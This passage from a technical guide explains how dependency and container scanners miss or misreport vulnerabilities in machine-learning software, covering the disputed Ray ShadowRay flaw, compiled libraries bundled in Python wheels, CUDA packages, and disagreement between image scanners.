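Anyscale fixed four other flaws that researchers reported at about the same time, but disputed this one. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that the missing login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so the missing login gives someone with dashboard access nothing that Ray doesn't already offer. Anyscale held that protection has to come from the network around the cluster, and worried that a login would give users false confidence and lead them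 to neglect that protection. It still promised to add a login in a later release as an extra layer.

Oligo Security, the company behind the ShadowMQ research, replied in March 2024 with evidence that many users had not protected their clusters. Its *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described attackers who used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and could also reach database passwords, SSH keys and tokens for Hugging Face and OpenAI. Oligo named the vulnerability ShadowRay and reported that popular deployment templates opened the dashboard to every network the machine was on. The industry experts its researchers consulted had not heard of the job interface.

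Anyscale describes Ray's design accurately, and strangers cannot reach an isolated cluster. But the design is safe only if every user configures the network correctly, and the attacks showed that many had not.

The size of the first campaign is uncertain. Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers but told TechTarget it had seen about 500 exposed addresses (*Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*). Both could be right, since one address can lead to many machines. Oligo estimated that the attacks had gone on for seven months, based on when a server used by the attackers began accepting connections. The earliest mining program the researchers noticed dated from February 2024. Anyscale said none of its customers had reported related malicious activity.

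*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also from Oligo, reported in November 2025 that the attacks had continued and that more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet. That figure counts exposed servers, whether or not they were compromised, and includes some decoys set up by security researchers. The new attackers used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster. They limited themselves to about 60% of the processors and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reported that another security company, TXOne Networks, also found several groups exploiting the flaw.

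According to Oligo, many scanners ignored the CVE because it was disputed. OSV had no record of it in March 2024. Even a scanner that included disputed CVEs needed a package name and a suitable version range to match it to an installed package. The table shows the results of checking Ray 2.9.1 against different records of the same flaw.

| Record | Package and versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record, as converted by OSV | No PyPI package; only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 | No match |
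| GitHub, October 2024 | None | No match |
| GitHub, after its review in September 2025 | `ray` up to 2.49.2 | Match |
| PyPA, June 2026 | `ray` up to 2.49.2 | Match |

CERT.dk's *ghsa-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) preserves the October 2024 version of GitHub's record, which lists no affected packages. According to OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), GitHub reviewed the advisory on 30 September 2025, 22 months after it first appeared. PyPA published its own record nine months later.

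The newer records still end the affected range too early, at Ray 2.49.2. That was probably the latest release when GitHub reviewed the advisory, because the next release did not add the missing login. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-520*, which describes a different Ray flaw, cites the documentation for version 2.51.1 as evidence that the developers had still chosen not to add one. A scanner would report the disputed CVE for Ray 2.49.2 but not for 2.51.1, though both versions lack a login.

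Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, introduced a login based on a shared token but left it off by default. That default has its own CVE, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). The login was still optional in August 2026, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA added another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. This flaw let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's computer through Ray. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) of Anyscale writes that upgrading to 2.52.0 fixes the flaw, and advises teams to check lock files, base images and long-lived notebook environments for old copies of Ray.

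Ray is making token login the default. According to its documentation, version 2.59 turns it on for clusters that a script starts on its own machine, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. In version 2.59, `ray start --head` turns on token login only if a token already exists, and otherwise prints a warning. The token is sent unencrypted over ordinary HTTP, so the documentation still warns against exposing a cluster directly to the internet.

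A version number alone can't show whether a particular cluster is exposed. The example project has Ray 2.9.1 and gets a finding, but `train.py` never starts Ray, so there is no dashboard to attack. A cluster with version 2.51.1 and an open port would get no finding for the disputed CVE. Two quick checks give better evidence:

```bash
# In the repository and deployment files
grep -rnE "dashboard[-_]host|RAY_AUTH_MODE" .

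# From a machine that should not have access
nc -zv ray-head 8265
```

In the first result, a dashboard host of `0.0.0.0` means Ray accepts connections from every network the machine is on, and `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` means someone has turned the login off. In the second command, `ray-head` stands for the address of the cluster's main machine. If the connection succeeds, the team should close the port to outsiders, whatever the SCA report contains.

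## Finding compiled libraries hidden inside Python packages

A complete list of Python packages leaves out the compiled libraries bundled inside wheels, such as image decoders and encryption code. A scan can identify Pillow's version correctly and still miss a flaw in a library that Pillow ships.

### How the libraries get into a wheel

A package that relies on C libraries needs them on every machine that runs it, but Linux distributions supply different versions, and some supply none. Under the manylinux standard, a wheel may count on only a short list of system libraries and has to carry the rest. The usual tool for packing them is auditwheel. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, describe how it works. Developers first compile the package in a container that holds a particular Linux distribution. Auditwheel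 then finds the libraries that the compiled code needs and treats each one outside the permitted list as follows:

1. It copies the library into a folder in the wheel whose name ends in `.libs`.
2. It adds eight characters to the file name, taken from a hash of the original file (a code computed from the file's contents). For example, `libxml2.so.2.9.1` becomes `libxml2-3998bec4.so.2.9.1`.
3. It edits the package's compiled code so that it loads the renamed copy instead of the system's.

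The new name prevents a clash when two packages bring different copies of the same library. But `apt upgrade` updates only the system's copy, not the one in the wheel. The original manylinux standard warned that developers who bundle a library such as OpenSSL "assume responsibility for prompt updates".

Pillow's wheel contains 16 libraries that auditwheel put there, according to Larson (2025), in *PEP 770*, a Python standard discussed below. PyTorch ships `libgomp`, a library from the GCC compiler project that spreads work over processor cores. This command lists such files in the example image:

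```bash
docker run --rm --entrypoint sh example-train -c '
  find /usr/local/lib/python3.10/dist-packages -name "*.so*" |
  grep -vE "cpython-|abi3"
'
```

The `grep` command removes most of the packages' own extension modules, whose names usually contain one of those two markers. A few remain, such as Ray's `_raylet.so`. The rest of the output falls into a few groups.

| Folder | Example | Whose code it is |
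|---|---|---|
| `Pillow.libs/` | `libwebp`, `libpng`, `liblzma` | Image and compression projects |
| `numpy.libs/` | OpenBLAS, `libgfortran` | A linear algebra project and GCC |
| `torch/lib/` | `libgomp` | GCC |
| `torch/lib/` | `libtorch.so` | PyTorch itself |
| `nvidia/` | `libcudnn.so.9` | NVIDIA |

PyTorch keeps `libgomp` beside its own libraries, so a search limited to folders ending in `.libs` would miss it.

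Relatively few packages bundle compiled libraries, but many others depend on those that do. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that 2,088 of the 100,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI contain compiled files beyond their own extension modules. About 29% of the 100,000 depend on at least one of these 2,088, directly or through other packages.

### Why scanners miss them

A wheel's metadata lists the Python packages it requires but has no field for the compiled libraries bundled inside it. The operating system's package records don't list these libraries either, because pip installed them. A scanner that relies on these two sources therefore can't find them. Larson, in *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, installed Pillow and scanned the environment with OSV-Scanner and Syft, a free tool that writes SBOMs. Both scanners listed the Python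 packages but none of the bundled libraries.

One of those libraries, `libwebp`, had a flaw that attackers were exploiting in 2023 (CVE-2023-4863), and opening an image with Pillow could trigger it. Pillow 10.0.1 included a fixed copy, but the example project uses 10.0.0, which has the vulnerable one. An ordinary scan will probably still report the flaw, because PyPA's database has a separate advisory for Pillow. As with the copied code in ShadowMQ, the match depends on someone having filed that separate advisory.

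### Why version numbers mislead

After finding a compiled library, a scanner must still determine whether it is vulnerable. Linux distributions often keep an old version of a library for years and add security fixes to it, a practice called backporting. Debian 9, for example, has OpenSSL 1.1.0l, from September 2019. In October 2025, Debian released a revision of that package, `1.1.0l-1~deb9u11`, with a fix for a flaw disclosed that year. The upstream version, the number OpenSSL's developers assigned, is still 1.1.0l, so a scanner that compares only this number with an advisory will report flaws that Debian has already fixed.

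File names can be even less informative. The 3 in `libcrypto.so.3` indicates which programs the library is compatible with, but the file could be from any of many OpenSSL releases.

INSIGHT, a research tool from 2022, identified vendored libraries by their similarity to known upstream versions. Alexopoulos and colleagues could not obtain the tool, so they checked its developers' public bug reports for five popular packages, which covered 13 libraries. Twelve of the 13 were already fixed or had never been affected, and in nine cases INSIGHT had also misidentified the upstream version. The researchers then picked ten more of its findings at random, and eight were false alarms.

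One of the 13 was the copy of OpenSSL in `pymssql`, a database package. It came from a Debian revision that already contained the fix for the reported flaw. However, `pymssql` releases up to 2.3.10 were vulnerable to a different OpenSSL flaw, from 2023; a bundled library receives no backported fixes after the wheel is built.

### PEP 770: an SBOM inside the wheel

PEP 770 lets developers record what a wheel contains by including one or more SBOM files in an `sboms` folder within the wheel's `.dist-info` folder. Installers must copy these files along with the package. The standard recommends the common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, but requires neither. Because it adds a folder rather than a new metadata field, tools could adopt it without waiting for changes to PyPI and pip.

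If a library comes from an operating-system package, the SBOM can record the exact package and revision. An example in the standard is `pkg:rpm/almalinux/libssl3@3.2.0`, which identifies the `libssl3` package from the AlmaLinux distribution. A scanner can look this up in AlmaLinux's advisories, which account for backported fixes. When Larson rebuilt Pillow with a development version of auditwheel that writes such an SBOM, a new scan found the bundled libraries that the earlier one had missed.

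In the discussion thread *SBOMs for Python packages project*, one participant objected that these identifiers make vendored copies look like ordinary system packages. Larson replied that scanners need them to find the matching vulnerability records. The difference still affects how a vulnerability is fixed. If a finding names an AlmaLinux package but the file is in `Pillow.libs`, the fix is to upgrade Pillow.

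Linux distributions can use the same folder for their own patched Python packages. In *Encoding "origin" in wheel and dist-info metadata (for downstream security backports)*, a contributor shows an SBOM that identifies Fedora's copy of pip 25.1.1 as revision `25.1.1-14.fc43`. Fedora could put the revision in the Python version number, as Echo does with its Ray builds, but some programs can't read version numbers in that form.

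Build tools were the first to adopt the standard. Larson reports in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that auditwheel and two related projects adopted it in 2025, as did Fedora and Red Hat, and that over 300 projects on PyPI were shipping SBOMs. In March 2026, 238 of 15,021 popular packages (about 1.6%) had one. Packages with nothing bundled inside them don't need one, so the low share is less discouraging than it looks. When Larson counted, only 212 of the 5,000 most downloaded packages (4.2%) contained libraries added by auditwheel.

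NumPy was not yet among the adopters. The notes in NumPy's release repository, in a copy from June 2026, describe SBOMs as an aim that the project has not implemented. For `torch`, the NVIDIA packages and everything else in an image, a team can check the installed copies directly:

```bash
docker run --rm --entrypoint sh example-train -c '
  find /usr/local/lib/python3.10/dist-packages -path "*/sboms/*"
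'
```

The four packages pinned in the example will produce no results because they all predate the standard, but some of their unpinned dependencies may produce results.

An SBOM can also be incomplete. The SBOM that auditwheel generates lists libraries copied from operating-system packages but omits those that developers compiled themselves, such as OpenBLAS, which NumPy uses for much of its linear algebra. PyPI's *Provides OpenBLAS for python packaging* describes a wheel that contains OpenBLAS and the Fortran libraries it needs, and that exists mainly so that NumPy and SciPy can copy OpenBLAS from it. A NumPy SBOM would need a separate entry for OpenBLAS.

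### How PyXSieve traces a library

PyXSieve, the tool that Alexopoulos and colleagues built, takes a wheel and a list of vulnerable functions and determines, without an SBOM, whether the package's Python code can reach any of those functions.

PyXSieve first works out the full set of Python dependencies from the wheels' metadata. It then opens each wheel and lists the compiled files. Every compiled file on Linux contains the names of the libraries it loads, so PyXSieve can add these libraries to the dependency tree.

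The next step is to find each vendored library's origin. Auditwheel edits some of the libraries it copies, so the hash of the file in the wheel may no longer match the original's hash, but the eight characters in the file name still do. PyXSieve looks them up with the library's name in a database built from old and current packages of Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora, CentOS and other distributions. For instance, the file `libxml2-3998bec4.so.2.9.1` comes from revision `2.9.1-6.el7_9.6` of a Red Hat package.

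Eight hexadecimal characters allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different values. For a library with *n* versions in the database, the chance that any two share a value is roughly *n*(*n* − 1) / (2 × 2³²). For libxml2, which has about 400 versions, the chance is around 1 in 50,000, and the researchers found no such collision.

If the lookup fails, PyXSieve assumes that the developers compiled the library from its original source code. It loads the library and calls the function that returns its version, such as `OpenSSL_version()`. Each library needs its own short routine, and the researchers wrote 50. They checked 94 results against the packages' build instructions, and 91 were correct. In the other three cases, another package manager had compiled the library.

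PyXSieve then builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. It uses one program to map the Python code, another to map the compiled code, and PyXray to find the points where Python calls into a compiled module. The combined graph can show a path from a function in one Python package, through a second package, to a vulnerable function in a C library.

### The scppin example and an objection to it

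The study illustrates this with `scppin`, a small biology package that depends on `igraph`, a library for working with networks. The `igraph` wheel contains the libxml2 file above, which has a flaw in its `xmlBuildQName` function (CVE-2025-6021). PyXSieve found a path from `scppin`'s `load_network` function through `igraph` to `xmlBuildQName`.

According to the study, `igraph` also depends on `pycairo`, which loads the system's copy of Cairo, a drawing library with a flaw. Programs reach this flaw through `igraph.plot`, which `scppin` never calls, so it doesn't affect `scppin`. The scanner Trivy reported the Cairo flaw but missed the one in libxml2.

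nocomplexity, in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerabilities in Python Applications*, objected that neither `scppin` nor `igraph` depends on `pycairo`. The blog's author, who develops a SAST tool for Python, checked with his own tool and with Google's dependency database. The packages' documentation supports him. scPPIN-py lists six required packages, including `igraph` but not `pycairo`, and igraph needs `pycairo` or a substitute only for one of its two plotting methods. Half of the example therefore fails for an ordinary installation, which would have no Cairo path to rule out.

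The libxml2 half of the example does not depend on `pycairo`, but it also has a problem. The study describes `igraph` 0.11.9 as containing different copies of libxml2 in different places, but its results list only earlier releases as vulnerable. According to its documentation, `scppin` works with any `igraph` release from 0.11.0, so a new installation would normally get a later release. The example is a fair illustration of how a hidden library can matter, but it is weak evidence that `scppin` users are at risk today.

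The blog also objects that the tool and its data are unavailable. This objection is more serious, because outsiders can't easily check the totals below without them.

### What the study found

PyXSieve identified the origin of 55.6% of all vendored libraries and 63.1% of those whose projects have had at least one CVE. It did much better on common libraries. The 63 most frequent names account for half of the copies from projects with a CVE, and PyXSieve identified the origin of 96.3% of those copies.

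The researchers then chose one CVE for each of ten common libraries and searched the latest wheels of the 100,000 packages. The table shows six of the ten.

| Library | Packages that bundle it | Flagged by upstream version | Flagged once the origin is known | Flaw reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCRE2 | 70 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| curl | 67 | 37 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenSSL | 241 | 179 | 102 | 6 |
| FreeType | 64 | 54 | 34 | 3 |
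| FFmpeg | 53 | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| HDF5 | 61 | 47 | 47 | 15 |

The study's figure of up to 97% fewer false positives comes from PCRE2, a text-matching library that developers nearly always copy from a distribution. Tracing the origin made no difference for HDF5, a data format library common in science, because the vulnerable copies came straight from the original project and had no backported fixes. The 49% drop in flagged cases across all ten libraries, from 538 to 273, is a better guide to what a team could expect.

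In 39 packages, the Python code could reach the vulnerable function. Together these packages have over 47 million downloads a month, about three quarters of them for `pymssql`. Their developers had fixed 24 of the 39 when the study appeared. Checking more CVEs would presumably raise the total, since most of these libraries have had many.

For nine of the ten flaws, the researchers also took a popular package that had shipped the vulnerable library and looked for other packages that pin an affected release of that package. They found 3,831, of which 312 could reach the flaw. Most of the 3,831 packages, 3,424 in all, pin a Pillow release that the researchers counted as affected by a flaw in FreeType, a library that draws text. Only 104 of them, a third of the 312, can reach the vulnerable function.

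The Pillow figures may be too high because the study treats every FreeType version before 2.13.3 as vulnerable, while the CVE's description covers versions only up to 2.13.0. The call graphs can miss real calls or include false ones, as with other tools that trace Python calls. A reachable flaw may also be impossible to exploit if an attacker cannot influence the input.

### Checking by hand

A team can get part of PyXSieve's benefit from commands that the main packages already provide:

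```bash
docker run --rm --entrypoint sh example-train -c '
  python3 -m PIL
  python3 -c "import numpy; numpy.show_config()"
  python3 -c "import torch; print(torch.__config__.show())"
'
```

The first prints the versions of FreeType, `libwebp` and several other libraries in Pillow. The second includes the OpenBLAS version, and the third lists the main libraries in the PyTorch build. These are upstream versions, so a library copied from a distribution can appear to have a flaw that the distribution has fixed. Comparing the eight characters in the file name with the hash of the library in the suspected distribution package can show whether the copy came from that package.

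It is also worth finding wheels that developers may have built on an outdated system. The build container for the `manylinux2014` standard uses CentOS 7, which stopped receiving security fixes in June 2024. Libraries copied from it since then lack any later fixes. Each installed package records its standard in a file named `WHEEL`:

```bash
docker run --rm --entrypoint sh example-train -c '
  cd /usr/local/lib/python3.10/dist-packages
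  grep -lE "manylinux2014|manylinux_2_17" *.dist-info/WHEEL
'
```

This is only a hint, because a wheel built on a newer system can carry the same label, and a supported container can also be out of date. Alexopoulos and colleagues found 654 projects that pin the version of cibuildwheel, a tool that selects the build container. Half of them were at least 286 days behind the latest release. If such a project doesn't update the container's packages before each build, its new wheels can contain libraries with flaws the distribution fixed long ago.

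The simplest way to fix a vulnerable vendored library is to install a newer release of the Python package. If there isn't one, a team can often compile the package from source, for instance with `pip install --no-binary pillow pillow`. The compiled package normally uses the operating system's libraries, which ordinary updates and scanners cover, but building the image then requires a compiler and the libraries' development files.

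### CUDA libraries installed through pip

NVIDIA's libraries are easier to list than to assess. The dozen that `torch` depends on are separate pip packages, so they appear in an SCA inventory, but their source code is mostly closed and advisories seldom use the pip names. A scan may therefore report no findings for `nvidia-cufft-cu12` only because no advisory matched the package name.

NVIDIA's security bulletins fill part of this gap. A bulletin for the CUDA Toolkit, which includes most of these libraries, lists each CVE with its severity, a short description and the toolkit release that fixes it. To use it, a team has to match package versions to toolkit releases. NVIDIA's release notes list the component versions in each toolkit. In the example, `nvidia-cublas-cu12` 12.4.5.8 and `nvidia-cufft-cu12` 11.2.1.3 both belong to CUDA 12.4 Update 1. cuDNN and NCCL, which handle neural-network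 operations and communication between GPUs, have their own release schedules, so they need a separate check.

The description matters as much as the version. Many CUDA Toolkit flaws are in `cuobjdump` and `nvdisasm`, command-line tools that inspect compiled GPU programs, and an attacker has to get someone to run the tool on a malicious file. None of the dozen NVIDIA packages is there to supply these tools, but the Triton package that `torch` also installs has its own copies:

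```bash
docker run --rm --entrypoint sh example-train -c '
  find / \( -name cuobjdump -o -name nvdisasm \) 2>/dev/null
'
```

An SCA inventory lists these files only as part of `triton`. A training job is unlikely to run them on untrusted files, so vulnerabilities in them are seldom urgent. Upgrading the CUDA base image would not replace them or the pip-installed copies of the other libraries.

NVIDIA's bulletins cover only the flaws it has disclosed. They don't list all the open-source code inside a closed library, so a team that learns of a flaw in a common compression library may have to ask NVIDIA whether cuDNN contains that library.

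### Code compiled into another library

Static linking can hide even open-source libraries. A build tool copies the library's code into another file, leaving no separate file, name or hash to look up. PyXSieve looks for separate library files, so it would miss a statically linked one.

Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard*, about the company's effort to build PyTorch from source, mentions Intel's mathematics library MKL and the GPU linear algebra library MAGMA among PyTorch's parts. In the standard `torch` wheel, MKL is statically linked into PyTorch's own libraries, so it doesn't appear in a file listing, but the PyTorch command above prints MKL's version.

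PyXSieve can trace a library only if some Linux distribution also packages it. This limit affects machine learning in particular because, as Alexopoulos and colleagues note, the bundled files without a distribution package come from offshoots of projects such as TensorFlow.

The components inside Rust packages are easier to inventory, because Rust's build system already lists what it compiles in. Maturin's *SBOM (Software Bill of Materials)* explains how Maturin, a tool for building Python packages from Rust code, can turn that list into an SBOM and put it in the wheel. Transformers depends on two packages built with Maturin, `tokenizers` and `safetensors`, so SBOMs in their newer releases could cover compiled-in code that has no separate file. For C and C++ code, developers usually have to write the SBOM entries themselves.

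## Scanning container images

An image scanner checks everything that the cluster unpacks and runs, including the operating system. A container image is a stack of layers. Each layer is an archive of the files that one step of the `Dockerfile` added, changed or deleted, and the base image supplies the layers at the bottom. The scanner never starts the container. It works as follows:

1. It unpacks the layers and combines them into the file system that the job would see.
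2. It reads the operating system's package records. On Ubuntu, these are in the file `/var/lib/dpkg/status`.
3. It looks for Python's `.dist-info` folders and the equivalent records of other languages.
4. It combines the results into an inventory, which it can save as an SBOM.
5. It matches each component to advisories, normally Ubuntu's for Ubuntu packages and PyPA's or GitHub's for Python packages.
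6. If asked, it searches the files and the image's settings for secrets and risky configuration.

If a step in the `Dockerfile` deletes a file from an earlier layer, the new layer only hides it. A scanner that reports on the combined file system correctly leaves out a package that a later step removed. But anyone who can download the image can still extract a deleted password from the earlier layer, so a search for secrets should cover every layer, as TruffleHog's `docker` command does.

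### Scanning the example image

Trivy runs all six steps with one command. Syft and Grype split the work, with Syft writing the SBOM and Grype matching it to advisories.

```bash
docker build -t example-train .

# Trivy
trivy image --scanners vuln,secret \
  --image-config-scanners misconfig,secret \
  --format json -o trivy.json example-train

# Syft and Grype
syft example-train -o syft-json=sbom.json
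grype sbom:sbom.json -o json > grype.json
```

The second Trivy option checks the image's own settings, including environment variables, where people often leave credentials by accident. Trivy's *container image* calls the ordinary misconfiguration scan "not useful in most cases" for images, because that scan mainly looks for deployment files such as Kubernetes settings.

A team should consistently use either direct scans or SBOM scans. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) compared the findings from a direct scan with those from an SBOM the same tool generated. The overlap was 55% for Trivy and 59% for Grype.

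Secret scans of whole images produce many false positives. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, ran six scanners on 52,895 widely used images from Docker Hub, the largest public collection. TruffleHog reported at least one secret in 76.9% of them. In a random sample of 1,100 of these reports, the researchers found three plausible credentials, and about 60% of the sample was package checksums and operating-system data. It is therefore better to start with the layers the team added. In the example, those layers contain `train.py`, so anyone who can download the image can read a token left in that file.

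The same study checked settings with a tool called Dockle, which found at least one problem in 98% of images. The example has two of the most common problems. It has no health check, a command that tests whether a service still responds, but a training job that ends by itself hardly needs one. It also runs as root, as 79% of the images did. Running as root matters more, because an attacker who gets code to run in the job has full rights inside the container. A `USER` line in the `Dockerfile` fixes this if the new user can write to the output folder.

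### Which layer a finding comes from

The repair depends on which step installed the vulnerable component. Trivy records a layer identifier with each finding, and Docker can list the identifiers of the base image's layers, so a short script can separate the two groups:

```bash
base=nvidia/cuda:12.4.1-cudnn-runtime-ubuntu22.04
docker pull "$base"
docker image inspect "$base" \
  --format '{{json .RootFS.Layers}}' > base.json

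jq -r --slurpfile base base.json '
  .Results[] | .Vulnerabilities[]? |
  [ (if (.Layer.DiffID | IN($base[0][])) then "base" else "own" end),
    .PkgName, .InstalledVersion, .VulnerabilityID, .Severity ] | @tsv
' trivy.json | sort -u > findings.tsv

cut -f1 findings.tsv | sort | uniq -c
```

The last command counts the findings in each group. If the `Dockerfile` was built on an older copy of the base image, the identifiers won't match and every finding will appear under "own".

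| Step | What it adds | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| `FROM` | Ubuntu's core packages, CUDA and cuDNN | A newer or smaller base image |
| `RUN apt-get` | Python, pip and git | A rebuild without the cache |
| `RUN pip3` | The packages in `requirements.txt` and their dependencies | A new version number |
| `COPY` | `train.py` and `config.yaml` | An edit to the file |

Grype's output also lists layers, but these can be misleading for Ubuntu packages. Ubuntu records all installed packages in one file, and the `apt-get` step rewrites that file, so the base image's packages can appear to come from the team's own layer. Scanning the base image separately and subtracting its findings avoids this problem with any scanner.

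### Why training images are large

NVIDIA publishes its CUDA images in three sizes. According to NVIDIA's *Container images*, `base` contains the minimum needed to start a CUDA program, `runtime` adds the shared libraries, and `devel` adds compilers, debugging tools, headers and static libraries. Headers and static libraries are needed only to build software. People often choose `devel` because one package failed to install without a compiler, and then keep it for every job. Installing the default CUDA packages by hand also enlarges the image, by more than 1 GB according to *Creating custom Docker images with CUDA*, part of the documentation for Sarus, a container program for supercomputers.

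Installing a compiler also installs `linux-libc-dev`, which holds the Linux kernel's header files. Scanners report kernel flaws against this package, although a container uses the host's kernel. Installing `python3-pip` on Ubuntu 22.04 brings in a compiler and these headers unless the `--no-install-recommends` option is set, as it is in the example's `Dockerfile`.

Duplication is another cause. The example has two copies of cuDNN. Shared images are often worse, because a team that builds one image for everybody may include PyTorch, TensorFlow, a notebook server and tools for people who have since left.

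### The 2022 study of 15 containers

Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a machine-learning container image a job uses in *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable*. They chose 15 combinations of an image, a model and a task, such as training or serving, with images from TensorFlow, PyTorch and NVIDIA. They recorded which files each job opened, then deleted the rest. For three of the containers, they ran the full job before and after the deletion and found essentially no change in speed or accuracy.

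Ordinary scanners can't properly assess the reduced images because the deletion also removes the package records the scanners rely on. The researchers therefore scanned the original images with Grype, traced each CVE to particular files, and checked whether those files were still in the reduced images.

Between 36% and 80% of each container's size was removable, as were 66% to 99% of the reported CVEs. The table shows five of the 15 results.

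| Image and task | Size removed | CVEs before | CVEs after | Critical before | Critical after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.12, fine-tuning BERT | 80% | 390 | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| NVIDIA's BERT image, fine-tuning | 78% | 1,836 | 346 | 66 | 54 |
| TorchServe, serving BERT | 58% | 693 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| TensorFlow Serving 2.4, serving ResNet | 53% | 887 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| TensorFlow 2.4, training Mask R-CNN | 36% | 1,612 | 425 | 13 | 12 |

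The 15 containers used only eight distinct images, so the effective sample is smaller than 15. The TensorFlow 2.4 image appears four times, with the same 1,612 CVEs each time.

Deletion was also less effective against the most serious flaws. Across the first container listed for each of the eight images, it removed 74% of all findings but only 24% of the critical ones, which fell from 202 to 153. Many of the non-critical findings were never a threat. For example, 462 of the 887 CVEs in TensorFlow Serving, which had the best result, were in `linux-libc-dev`, a package of kernel headers.

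Most of the CVEs came from ordinary Linux packages, even though machine-learning packages accounted for most of the removable size. Grype reported 218 CVEs for TensorFlow 2.6.0, three for SciPy, and one each for PyTorch 1.12.1, Transformers, ONNX and the distributed-training library Horovod. Zhang and colleagues asked whether machine-learning packages are safer or have just had less scrutiny.

Later records support the second explanation. The 2025 advisory for `torch.load` covers every PyTorch version before 2.6.0, so a scan of the same old image today would report at least one more flaw in PyTorch. Liu and colleagues studied 52 language-model repositories and concluded that machine-learning packages were the riskiest dependencies. The most common flaws (32.5%) let an attacker crash a program or exhaust its resources. The gap between TensorFlow's 218 CVEs and PyTorch's one is probably also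 due to how each project reports flaws, since PyTorch doesn't count many known dangers as vulnerabilities.

Deleting whole files misses unused code inside the files that remain. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) examines the compiled libraries of PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Transformers. A PyTorch job that trained a small image model loaded 113 libraries totalling 3.8 GB, but 68% of their CPU code and 75% of their GPU code could be removed because the job didn't need it. At least 80% of the removed blocks of GPU code were for other GPU models. One PyTorch library had code for six GPU architectures, although a job on one kind of GPU uses code for only one.

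The 2025 study measured size and speed but did not measure vulnerabilities. A version-based scan would report the same findings for a trimmed copy of PyTorch as for the full one, because the version number stays the same.

### Why two counts for one image differ

*Beyond Zero* (Fernandez, Hegde and Smyth, 2024), a conference talk by staff of the image vendor Chainguard, reported 1 critical and 5 high-severity CVEs in the official PyTorch runtime image. PyVideo's description of the same talk gives 30 critical and 256 high, and another published count is 1 critical and 23 high. All three counts could be accurate. PyTorch released a new version about every five weeks at the time, so the two accounts of the talk may refer to different builds, but neither specifies the scanner or the exact image.

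The number of findings for an unchanged image tends to rise with later scans because researchers keep finding flaws in published software. Repo1's *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, from the US Defense Department's collection of hardened images, records 12 new findings from continuous monitoring of a PyTorch 2.6.0 image. Repo1 lists 33 for another 2.6.0 image that is past its end of life.

An image tag such as `latest` can later point to a different image, and the `runtime` and `devel` tags of the same release have very different contents. Only the digest, a hash of the image's contents, identifies one exact image.

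A scanner that used only Ubuntu's advisory data would not report the 2026 `torch.load` flaw in a copy of PyTorch installed with pip. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* covers only Ubuntu's own `pytorch` package, which it lists as "Needs evaluation" for Ubuntu 22.04 and "Not in release" for 24.04. PyPA has one record of the flaw under `torch` and a second under `pytorch`, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) reproduces the second.

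Trivy normally uses the severity rating from the Linux distribution that supplies a package, which may be lower than the general CVSS score. In the Docker Hub study, Trivy rated 3.3% of its findings critical, compared with 9.8% for OSV-Scanner. Trivy reported more vulnerabilities in total but fewer than half as many critical ones. Some reports also omit vulnerabilities that have no fix yet, as Trivy's do with the `--ignore-unfixed` option.

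Ubuntu builds both `openssl` and `libssl3` from the same source code, so one OpenSSL flaw can count as one finding if counted by source, or two if counted by package. *SBOMproof* (2025) found that scanners recognize roughly the same packages but report them differently for reasons like this. The Repo1 record lists one flaw in the `glib2` library twice because two scanners reported it.

To make a count comparable later, a team should save the image's identifier, the scanner's version, the date of its vulnerability database and the command it ran. These commands print the first three for the example:

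```bash
docker image inspect --format '{{.Id}}' example-train
trivy --version     # includes the database date
grype version
grype db status
```

### How much scanners disagree

Churakova and colleagues ran seven scanners on 48 Docker Hub images. The scanners' totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 findings. They calculated the overlap between two scanners by dividing the number of findings both reported by the number at least one reported. Trivy and Grype had the highest overlap, at 69%. Most pairs were below 40%, and no finding appeared in all seven reports.

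Differences in the scanners' vulnerability databases explained much of the disagreement. Pairs that used similar databases tended to have similar results, with a correlation of 0.88. Different naming systems were not the main cause, since limiting the comparison to findings with CVE numbers raised the agreement between Trivy and Grype only to 76%.

The Docker Hub study found even less agreement. Its three vulnerability scanners, Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner, together reported 80.7 million distinct combinations of a flaw and a package within an image. Only 2.7% of these were reported by all three scanners, and 66.8% were reported by just one of the three.

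Those figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Trivy failed on about 20% of the images, mostly because parallel scans competed for its cache, and the study counted the missing results as disagreements. The study also matched findings by package name, so it would count a flaw twice if one scanner listed it under `openssl` and another under `libssl3`. A script that ignores scan errors may treat a failed scan as a clean one.

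A single package can account for most of the difference between scanners' results. In *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis* (2020), the scanner Anchore reported 4,453 vulnerabilities that two other scanners did not, and all but ten of these were in `linux-libc-dev`.

Kapelinski and colleagues recommend running at least two scanners with different databases. This is good advice for an occasional audit. However, neither study checked which findings were correct, so a longer combined list isn't necessarily better. For routine tracking, one scanner with fixed settings gives figures a team can compare from week to week.

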